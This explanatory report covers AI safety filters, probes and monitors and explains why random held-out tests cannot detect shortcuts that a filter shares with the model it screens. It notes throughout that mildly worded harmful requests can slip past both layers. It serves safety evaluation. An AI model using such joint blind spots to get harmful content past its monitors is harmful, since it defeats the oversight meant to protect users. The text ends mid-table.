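# Why in-distribution held-out tests cannot reveal shortcuts shared by a safety classifier and the model it screens

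## Safety filters, held-out tests and shortcuts

A safety filter is a classifier that takes a request to a language model, or the model's response, and returns a verdict on whether to block it. Engineers also call these classifiers guard models, guardrails or safety monitors. Companies use them to screen a model that they have already trained to refuse harmful requests. They hope that a harmful request that gets past either the filter or the screened model will be stopped by the other. Whether this happens depends on how far the two have learned the same shortcuts from similar data. The most common test of a filter uses examples held back at random from the data its developers collected, and it is a poor way to detect these shared shortcuts.

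### How filters work

A filter can block a request before the screened model answers it, or check the answer before the user receives it. Large deployments do both. *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and offline detection of abuse as OpenAI's layers of defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the filters for biological, chemical and cyber risks. A fast classifier scans every conversation and flags those that touch on one of these subjects. A slower model then decides whether the flagged text falls into a forbidden category of a written taxonomy, and blocks it if so. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal computation while it writes. If that computation resembles what precedes harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears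 or blocks it.

The traditional safety filter is a fine-tuned text classifier. Developers collect thousands of texts, label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train a language model, often a small one, until its output matches the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the policy. It has to infer the rule from whatever features the unsafe examples share and the safe ones lack, and these may include features other than harmfulness.

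gpt-oss-safeguard itself works differently. It is a language model that receives the policy together with the text and reasons, in words, about how the policy applies. Its users can change the policy without retraining anything. The price is time and computation, and OpenAI has observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. Labels play a part here too. OpenAI trained the internal version of this filter by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, so it could in principle pick up a stray cue from its examples, if less directly.

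A probe dispenses with the text altogether. Its input is the screened model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a conversation. In the simplest version, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses as a baseline, the probe has one list of learned weights, w. It multiplies the activations x of each token by these weights, adds up the products, and averages over the n tokens:

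score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Since the screened model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to reach a decision, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. A probe may therefore detect harm in a request that the model goes on to answer. But if a disguise makes the activations for a harmful request look like those for a harmless one, the probe fails along with the model. The tie between probe and model is even closer in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a probe trained on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, using labels from a classifier that was itself a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.

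### What a random split guarantees

To test a text classifier, developers shuffle their corpus of labelled examples and set part of it aside, often a tenth or a fifth. They train the classifier on the rest and score it on the held-out part. The score is meaningful because shuffling makes both parts samples from the same distribution, which is the process that produced the texts and labels, including its proportions of blunt and polite wording, long and short texts, and texts from different sources.

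D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a kind of contract. Write P for the distribution, f for the filter, and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong one prediction is. The quantity of interest is the average loss over texts X and labels Y from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The held-out score estimates this average well. If a classifier scores 95% on 10,000 held-out texts, its true accuracy on P is very probably within half a percentage point of that score, provided the developers have not repeatedly used the same texts to choose between versions.

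A held-out test supports conclusions only about average performance on future data from P, the distribution the test data came from. It doesn't show how a filter will perform on off-distribution data, which come from another source or process, such as users who phrase things unlike the people who wrote the corpus. It can also miss failures on rare kinds of text within P. If one text in a thousand belongs to some unusual kind, a filter can get all of them wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point. Nor does the test single out one filter as the right one, since the same training procedure can produce many filters with equal held-out scores that behave differently on other data (D'Amour and colleagues' "underspecification").

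### Recall, false positives and AUC

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake with very different consequences, so evaluators of filters usually count them separately. Suppose a video game forum wants a filter that flags posts about cheating. The filter gives every post a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score at or above a threshold the forum chooses. On ten test posts, the four about cheating score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other six score 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Recall is the share of posts about cheating that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other posts that it flags.

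| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random cheating post scores higher than a random non-cheating post. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the cheating post scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

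The cutoff between safe and unsafe can matter more than the choice of filter. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open filters on 79,331 samples. Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first with a recall of 84%. The researchers counted its middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall to 47% and put the filter in tenth place.

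### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures generated the same way, but could only guess once the link between shape and position was removed, because it had learned position rather than shape. Shape would also have solved the original task, as would size, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures generated the same way can tell these rules apart.

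This report is about the cue behind such a rule, a feature that predicts the label in the corpus but does not make the label true. A classic case comes from dermatology, where doctors may mark a suspicious spot with surgical ink. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed the same 130 spots, 107 of them benign and 23 melanomas, with and without violet ink. They gave the pictures to a neural network that already had European approval as a medical device. It wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign spots without ink and 58 with ink. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the ink, the number fell to 3, which suggests that other things in the surrounding skin had also misled the network. They suspect that melanomas in the training pictures carried ink more often than benign spots did.

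The AUC in that experiment fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the scores of both benign and malignant spots, so their ranking stayed largely the same even though dozens of benign spots crossed the threshold. A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that a filter is free of shortcuts.

In safety, the obvious candidate for a shortcut is vocabulary. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, but "kill" is also common in violent requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions like this. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of them outright and another 21.6% in part. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright. Those models are long superseded, but the researchers' diagnosis, "lexical overfitting", still fits some filters. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used the same questions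 to test Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement a developer specifies. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocked 24 of the 250, including a question about choking an opponent in judo, which got a harm score of 0.88.

### What is not a shortcut

The name "lexical overfitting" is a little misleading, because overfitting in the strict sense is a different fault. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new examples, even ones from the same distribution, so it scores high in training and low on a random held-out test. A shortcut also works on the held-out examples, so a model that relies on it still scores high there.

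Memorised test items also inflate a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task the model abandoned the flaw it had been given and used another published one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Fresh items of the same kind are the right remedy for memorisation, but they don't help with a shortcut because they contain the same cue.

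Label noise means that some labels are wrong. Scattered errors lower every filter's held-out score, even that of a filter with the right rule, and careful relabelling fixes them. A shortcut can exist even when every label is correct. For example, ink marks can be a shortcut for detecting melanoma even if every inked lesion labelled as melanoma really is one. Label errors can also create a shortcut when they follow a cue. If annotators tend to mark blunt but harmless texts as harmful, a filter that has learned bluntness agrees with them, and its answers are scored as correct on the held-out set because the same annotators made the same mistakes there.

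A safety filter can appear to rely on a shortcut when it only disagrees with the test's labels. Harsh and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, missed 18.9% of harmful texts in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones, and took this as a sign of keyword matching. Their figures for single categories make that doubtful. The 18.9% is the average for violence and self-harm, while harassment, profanity and threats together average almost exactly 83%, so profanity was apparently counted as "implicit". A keyword matcher should find profanity the easiest category to detect, yet Llama Guard missed 88% of it. A filter whose policy does not treat swearing as harm would produce the same pattern.

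### Whether filter and model fail together

A filter adds safety only on those requests that the screened model would otherwise have answered. Cognetti and Krishnamachari published enough detail to count them. They sent 720 prompts with harmful labels to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without Jev in front of it. The counts combine as follows:

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes |
|---|---|---|
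| Model alone answers | 510 | 17 |
| Model alone refuses | 188 | 5 |

The filter blocked 698 of the 720 harmful requests, a recall of 97%. The model would have refused 188 of those anyway, so the filter made a difference on the other 510. It also raised refusals on the 250 harmless questions from 3 to 27. The 17 prompts in the top right cell are joint misses, harmful requests that the filter passes and the model answers.

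The rate of joint misses is the filter's miss rate multiplied by the rate at which the model answers the requests the filter missed. Here that is 22/720 × 17/22, or 2.4%. If the two failures were independent, the model would answer the filter's misses about as often as it answers other harmful prompts. Calculated separately for the two prompt collections, that predicts 19 joint misses, and 17 were observed, so this pair shows no sign of a common weakness. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on only 22 prompts. The model also answers 73% of harmful requests, so it has little ability to refuse that a filter could duplicate. In addition, a request counted as answered if a keyword search found no refusal. When one of the researchers read 40 of the model's answers, 34 were actually harmful.

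When a model is well trained, the number of harmful requests that get through depends mostly on how often the filter misses the ones the model answers. Suppose the model answers 2% of harmful requests and the filter misses 5%. If their failures are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand gets through both. If the filter misses every harmful request that the model answers, twenty in a thousand get through, the same as with no filter. The two separate scores are 2% and 5% in both cases, so they cannot distinguish between them.

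OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by keeping refusal training in biology separate from the training of its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". But separate runs on similar examples can teach similar cues, so the benefit depends on how different the examples are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a hint of how strongly failures can cluster. On an earlier model family, the company's monitor caught 87.7% of high-risk biology cases from the prompt, 89.7% from the model's response, and 94.8% overall. If "overall" means that either scan caught the case, the overall figure would have been 98.7% had the misses been unrelated. The monitor actually missed 5.2% of cases, four times the share that unrelated misses would imply. The ratio is nearly the same in cybersecurity. Some overlap is expected, since some cases are surely hard for any classifier and both scans belong to one monitor.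 Making the same comparison between a monitor and the model it screens requires the model's answers to the requests that the monitor missed, and neither layer's own recall includes them.

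## Underspecification: equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

A developer who trains the same filter twice, changing only the random numbers that enter the process, usually gets two filters with almost identical held-out scores that may still behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues treat this underspecification as a property of the pipeline, meaning everything that turns training data into a finished model, including the type of network, the training procedure and the held-out test at the end. Let F be all the models of the chosen type. With R(f) again standing for average loss on the training distribution, the near-optimal models form the set

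F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

where R_min is the lowest average loss that any model in F achieves, and ε is a tolerance too small to matter in practice. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. Which one it does return depends on choices that nobody considers important, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. F* may well contain a filter that judges harm by the right features, but the held-out test does not favour it over a filter that counts rude words.

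In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) propose measuring underspecification as the share of F taken up by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation loss but disagree with each other on almost every off-distribution input. Taken literally, this is too strict for a filter, which has only two possible verdicts. A third model that disagrees with the second on almost every input must agree with the first on almost every input, so the group can never have more than two members. Their practical method is more useful. They train several copies of a model together, with a penalty that pushes each copy to respond to different features of the input, and count how many still reach a low loss. The more copies that do, the less the data determine the result. They conclude that a developer cannot use in-distribution scores to pick the best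 model for off-distribution use without adding some assumption, for example about which features ought to matter.

### Structural failure

A model can also rely on a shortcut because the best model on the training distribution has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure. One of their examples is the surgical ink around skin lesions. Doctors who marked a lesion may have known things that the picture does not show, so the ink carries information about the diagnosis that the rest of the picture lacks. A network that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out pictures from the same clinics. In the stars and moons example, by contrast, shape would have worked as well as position.

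If the failure is structural, a filter without the shortcut will score lower on the held-out test, and the developer has to accept that or change the data. If the pipeline is underspecified, a filter without the shortcut can score just as well, so the developer needs some other way to recognise it. A structural conflict should also produce the same defect each time the filter is retrained, whereas underspecification lets the defects vary between runs.

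### One growth rate, many epidemics

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into those still susceptible (S), those infected (I) and those recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. The task is to estimate β and D from the number of infections in the first weeks and then forecast the rest. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so S is close to N and the middle equation becomes

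dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference and say almost nothing about β and D separately. Suppose infections grow by about 10% a day, so that β − 1/D = 0.1. Many pairs of values fit equally well, but they lead to very different peaks. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which gives:

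| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 30% |

In a city of a million people, the first forecast has about 15,000 people ill at the peak and the last has 300,000. More data from the same early weeks would not help choose between them. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by setting D directly from outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

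The same ambiguity arises whenever two features nearly always occur together. For example, many genetic variants are close to duplicates of each other in a given population, so researchers building genetic risk scores group them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. All the scores did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants of other backgrounds, and their rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Blunt wording and harmful intent could similarly occur together in a safety corpus.

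### Retraining a network fifty times

The members of F* are hard to list for a neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample them by training the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal and run the networks on stress tests. Variation on a stress test counts as evidence of underspecification if it is large, is not predicted by the held-out scores, and reflects lasting differences between the networks rather than luck on particular test items.

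For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a separate, bigger collection. The stress tests included the ImageNet test pictures with heavy pixelation or altered contrast. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

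| Network | Ordinary test | Pixelated | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. The larger network did much better on both stress tests, but its copies still varied far more there than on the ordinary test. Accuracy on ordinary pictures had little or no relation to accuracy on the corrupted ones.

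To check whether the copies differed only by luck, the researchers calculated how often accuracy differences as large as those observed would arise if errors fell at random among the copies. They did this for the ordinary test and for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. For ResNet-50, such differences would arise about one time in five on the ordinary test and one time in 500 on ObjectNet. So the copies were about equally good on ordinary pictures, but some were genuinely better than others on ObjectNet.

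Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary tests at a much larger scale. He trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier and split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of copies that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points. A developer who retrains a filter ten times and keeps the top scorer therefore gains almost nothing, even on data from the same source. Jordan adds that this no longer holds when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, because the copies then really do differ in performance.

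### Language models and their shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on underspecification in text models, using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained five copies of BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 resulting models agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

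The researchers then tested how far each model relied on gender. They asked, for instance, whether "a doctor is walking" was closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". A model that ignores gender should rate the two pairs the same. For each model, they correlated the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. Models with better task scores did not rely noticeably more or less on gender. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar gender correlations, so some of the reliance on gender was already there before fine-tuning on labelled examples.

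McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training set for this task, a second sentence made up of words from the first very often does follow, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, which swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%.

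Ordinary data can reveal the difference between these models if a researcher looks inside them as well as at their scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compares the ten of McCoy's models that resisted the overlap shortcut best with the ten that resisted it worst. The researchers joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another and measured the hybrid's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs. Hybrids of two models from the same group worked almost as well as the originals. Hybrids of models from different groups lost considerable accuracy when the join fell in the last quarter of the network. However, Brown and colleagues already knew which group each model belonged to and did not try to sort the models without that knowledge.

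### When a better test score carries over

A serious objection to drawing general lessons from these experiments is that, in many comparisons, models that do better on the held-out test also do better elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 image models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on one test set from the training distribution and another from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches the range near 0% and 100%, the points for several datasets fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and tested on a newly collected imitation of it, the held-out score explained 99.7% of the variation in the new score. For satellite pictures from later years the figure was 98.4%. Where such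 a line holds, models with equal held-out scores also do about equally well elsewhere, so underspecification hardly matters for average accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a line of this kind appears in a simple mathematical setting. Two classes of data form bell-shaped clouds around opposite points, and the shift weakens the signal, adds noise and moves the clouds in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions,

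Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ s · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve and s measures how much of the signal survives relative to the noise. If s is 0.7, a classifier that scores 95% on the held-out test should score about 87% elsewhere, and one that scores 85% should score about 77%. Both lose accuracy, but their order stays the same.

The proof assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. This exception matters for safety filters because people who want harmful answers will try different wordings until one works.

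The line also failed on one of the paper's own real datasets, Camelyon17. Models trained on it look for tumours in tissue samples, and the second test uses samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the held-out test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that a better held-out score can go with worse performance elsewhere. They retrained the last layer of ten networks trained for Camelyon17, using ten seeds for each network and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The trend was faint because the held-out scores hardly differed, but it became obvious when the researchers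 added models trained with a penalty that pushed them towards different features. They also found inverse relationships of varying strength on four of five other datasets, using ordinary training methods.

Earlier studies missed this trade-off, apparently because of how they selected and plotted their models. Teney and colleagues could make it disappear from their own data by keeping only the models trained for the full ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. Studies that keep only the models with the best held-out scores also miss it, because they discard the models that would reveal it.

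Their explanation is that some features predict the label in the training data but mislead elsewhere. They prove for a linear model that adding such a feature lowers the loss on the training distribution and raises it on the new one, if the feature's relation to the label changes enough. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a new one. That is a concern for safety corpora, where annotators often disagree.

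The two sides are compatible because they describe shifts of different kinds and sizes. If the new test closely resembles the old one, most features stay predictive, and the model that does better on one test does better on the other. With a larger shift, some features stop working, and models with equal held-out scores may differ or even reverse their ranking. With an extreme shift, all of them do badly. A filter's held-out score therefore predicts reasonably well how it will rank against other filters on next month's ordinary traffic, but it poorly predicts how the filter will handle polite requests for harmful help if nearly all the harmful requests in the corpus were blunt.

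### Moderation filters that disagree

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, applied the retraining method to filters for toxic speech. They started from the most accurate of the popular public filters, trained 40 copies on the dataset ToxiGen with different seeds, and kept the 35 that matched the original within a statistical margin. For 34.2% of texts across ToxiGen and three other datasets, at least one copy flagged the text and at least one did not. The copies sometimes disagreed even on texts where all the human annotators had agreed. With a second type of filter, 16 copies disagreed on 23.9% of texts.

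The headline number somewhat overstates the problem because it grows with the number of copies, and a text counts even if only one of the 35 disagrees. If a company replaced one copy with another, the verdict would change on 8.3% of texts on average. That is still a lot for a choice of random seed, which on those texts decides whether someone's post is taken down.

The same figures can be used to estimate how many errors the copies share. Because there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of two copies is wrong whenever they disagree. If both have an error rate e and they disagree on a share d of texts, they are both wrong on a share e − d/2 of texts. The share of one copy's errors that the other repeats is therefore 1 − d/(2e). The table uses the accuracy Gomez and colleagues measured for the original filter, on the assumption that the copies are about as accurate.

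| Dataset | Accuracy | Pairwise disagreement | Errors in common | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (used in training) | 83.4% | 6.8% | 80% | 17% |
| HateExplain | 67.8% | 8.4% | 87% | 32% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 8.7% | 88% | 36% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 8.4% | 90% | 42% |

Off the training distribution, accuracy falls sharply but disagreement between the copies barely rises, so they mostly make the same mistakes. Some of these mistakes will reflect differences of definition, since the datasets define toxicity differently and each copy applies the definition it learned. But definitions are unlikely to account for all of the overlap in mistakes, which is already large on ToxiGen itself.

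### Reward models that disagree

A reward model is similar to a classifier. It scores a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers use the scores to train the language model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. These models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, for example, they picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

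Reward models with similar scores on held-out tests disagreed when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select answers or train a model, because the answers that get high scores are unlike those in the reward models' training data. Given 16 candidate answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and they tended to overrate the same answers. This difference in agreement persisted as the models grew to three billion parameters. A safety classifier built on the screened model's own base, or on its activations, has a similar relationship to that model as two reward models from the same pretraining run have to each other.

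If reward models err in different ways, averaging several should cancel some of the errors, and it did to a degree. Summaries chosen by a typical single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

Averaging did not remove other errors, because every reward model in the group made them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the combined score, the share of its answers in list form rose to about half. The same happened when they trained it on three of the five reward models individually. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length when the training goal was quality, and shrank when it was factual accuracy. Eisenstein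 and colleagues suspect that training pushes the answers far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

More recent work has mostly looked for groups that need less computation or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several such designs, including one that puts multiple scoring heads on one shared network. That saves computation, but Eisenstein's results suggest it would do little about errors that come from the shared network.

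### How models can differ and still fail together

Underspecification concerns differences between models, so evidence for it is not evidence that two models share a shortcut. Taken alone, that evidence might even seem reassuring, because if seeds matter so much, the classifier and the model it screens may have picked up different cues.

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a theoretical case in which two simple networks had equal held-out error but different random weights. A small shift in the input distribution, designed against one network, tripled its error and barely affected the other. If filters and language models worked like this, an attacker who got past the filter would still have to defeat the screened model.

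The experiments on trained models are less comforting, because training lets some behaviours vary between models but fixes others. McCoy's 100 models scored from 0% to 66% on swaps of subject and object, but none scored above 4% on passive sentences, where the correct answer was that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". On the standard test, too, all 100 models got the same 526 of 9,815 examples wrong. These made up about a third of a typical model's errors, although some of them have doubtful labels. The BERT models in the gender test relied on the cue to different degrees, but the lowest correlation was 0.3, so all of them had learned it to some extent.

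An underspecified pipeline can still give a filter and the model it screens the same shortcut. Suppose 80 out of 100 runs of a pipeline pick up a certain cue and 20 do not, all with the same held-out score. If the filter and the screened model each behave like an independent random run, both will have the cue 64% of the time. The chance is probably higher if they start from the same pretrained network. If the failure is structural, so that the best score requires the cue, nearly every run will have it.

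The regular relationship that Miller and colleagues found is not much reassurance here either. One explanation for it, from Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, is that weaker models rarely get right what stronger models get wrong. Where that is true, the held-out score is a good guide to average accuracy elsewhere, but models' errors also overlap heavily, which is the condition for joint misses.

A developer can still learn something about this risk by retraining the filter several times and running each copy on a stress test. If the copies' scores vary widely, some of them lack the weakness, and the developer can look for one whose misses differ from those of the screened model. It is more worrying if every copy does badly. The cause may then lie in the data, the pretrained network or the way networks learn, and a screened model with a similar background may well have the same weakness.

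## Why a shared shortcut leaves no trace on a common split

A shortcut lowers a filter's score only on inputs where the cue disagrees with the truth. If the corpus has hardly any such inputs, a random test split of it will also have hardly any, and a filter and a screened model that rely on the same cue will both score well. To state this exactly, let C be the intent behind a request (harmful or harmless), S a surface cue (here, whether the wording is blunt or mild), Y the label an annotator recorded, and P, as before, the distribution that produced the corpus.

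### The argument

1. On P, the cue agrees with the label. Blunt requests carry the label "harmful" and mild ones the label "harmless".
2. The filter follows the cue. It blocks blunt requests and passes mild ones.
3. The screened model follows the cue. It refuses blunt requests and answers mild ones.
4. The test set is a random sample from P.

Both systems therefore get a perfect score. The filter blocks and the model refuses every test request labelled "harmful", because all of them are blunt, and both let through every request labelled "harmless", because all of those are mild. They never disagree, and there are no joint misses. If the annotators judged intent correctly, a filter that recognised harmful intent would produce the same results. It would differ from the cue-following filter only on requests that P never produces, such as a harmful request in mild wording, which the cue-following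 filter and the model would both let through.

The same is true of any two filters that agree on P. Let f and g be filters with f(x) = g(x) for every input x that P can produce, and draw test inputs x₁, …, xₙ from P. Then f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) for every i, so however large the sample, f and g have the same recall, the same false-positive rate, the same number of joint misses with a given model, and the same value for anything else a tester computes from the verdicts. The proof assumes nothing about how the filters work, but it covers only their verdicts. A researcher who compares their internal computations may still find a difference, as Brown and colleagues did with McCoy's models.

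P lacks positivity, the condition in causal inference that every relevant combination of features has some chance of occurring. D'Amour and colleagues link underspecification to a lack of positivity. To find out whether a filter responds to wording or to intent, a tester needs bluntly worded harmless requests or mildly worded harmful ones, and P has neither.

### How large a test has to be

Most corpora contain at least a few exceptions. Suppose two filters give different verdicts on a share d of the inputs from P. One random test item falls outside that share with probability 1 − d, so n items all fall outside it with probability

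(1 − d)ⁿ

If the filters differ on a fraction d of inputs, the chance that n random test items include none of those inputs is (1 − d)^n. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d), or about 3/d when d is small. A test therefore needs about 300 items if the filters differ on 1% of inputs, and about 30,000 if they differ on one input in 10,000. For a difference on one input in 1,000, Srivastava (2026) gives 2,996 items, or 4,606 for a 99% chance, in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*.

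Medical researchers use the same formula in reverse. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, consider a small trial in which none of the n patients has a certain side effect. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, which doctors know as the "rule of 3". A developer who finds no joint misses among 5,000 harmful test prompts can therefore be fairly confident that joint misses make up less than 0.06% of harmful requests from P. This figure does not carry over to real traffic if users word their requests differently.

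Srivastava also calculates how far off an estimate for real traffic can be. Take two systems that behave alike except on one kind of input, where one of them is safe and the other is not. That kind makes up a share ε of test inputs and δ of real ones. For at least one of the two systems, any estimate of the real failure rate from m random test items has an average error of at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

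where L is the difference in loss between safe and unsafe behaviour on those inputs, 1 at most. If mild wording occurs in one harmful test prompt in 10,000 but in 30% of real harmful requests, 5,000 test prompts leave an error of at least 4.5 percentage points, whatever method the tester uses.

In the worst case, a tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers does no better. Srivastava proves this by scattering the failing inputs at random, so earlier answers don't help locate them. Failures caused by a shortcut share a cue, so they are not scattered at random. A tester who suspects that the cue is wording can write mildly worded harmful requests on purpose instead of waiting for P to produce one.

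### An example with 10,000 prompts

Suppose a held-out test has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, and wording matches intent in 98% of each class:

| | Blunt wording | Mild wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | 4,900 | 100 |
| Harmless intent | 100 | 4,900 |

Filter A flags bluntly worded prompts. Filter B flags prompts with harmful intent but makes random mistakes on 2% of prompts. The screened model also responds to wording, refusing blunt requests and answering mild ones. Filter A misses the 100 mild harmful prompts and flags the 100 blunt harmless ones. Filter B also misses about 100 harmful prompts and flags about 100 harmless ones, but its mistakes are spread over both kinds of wording. Both filters have a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

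Filter A adds no protection, because the 100 mild harmful prompts it misses are exactly the ones the model answers. Filter B misses only about 2 of them. If real users send 5,000 harmful requests and 30% are mild, the model would answer 1,500. Filter A passes all of these, and filter B passes about 30.

| | Filter A (wording) | Filter B (intent) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the test | 98% | 98% |
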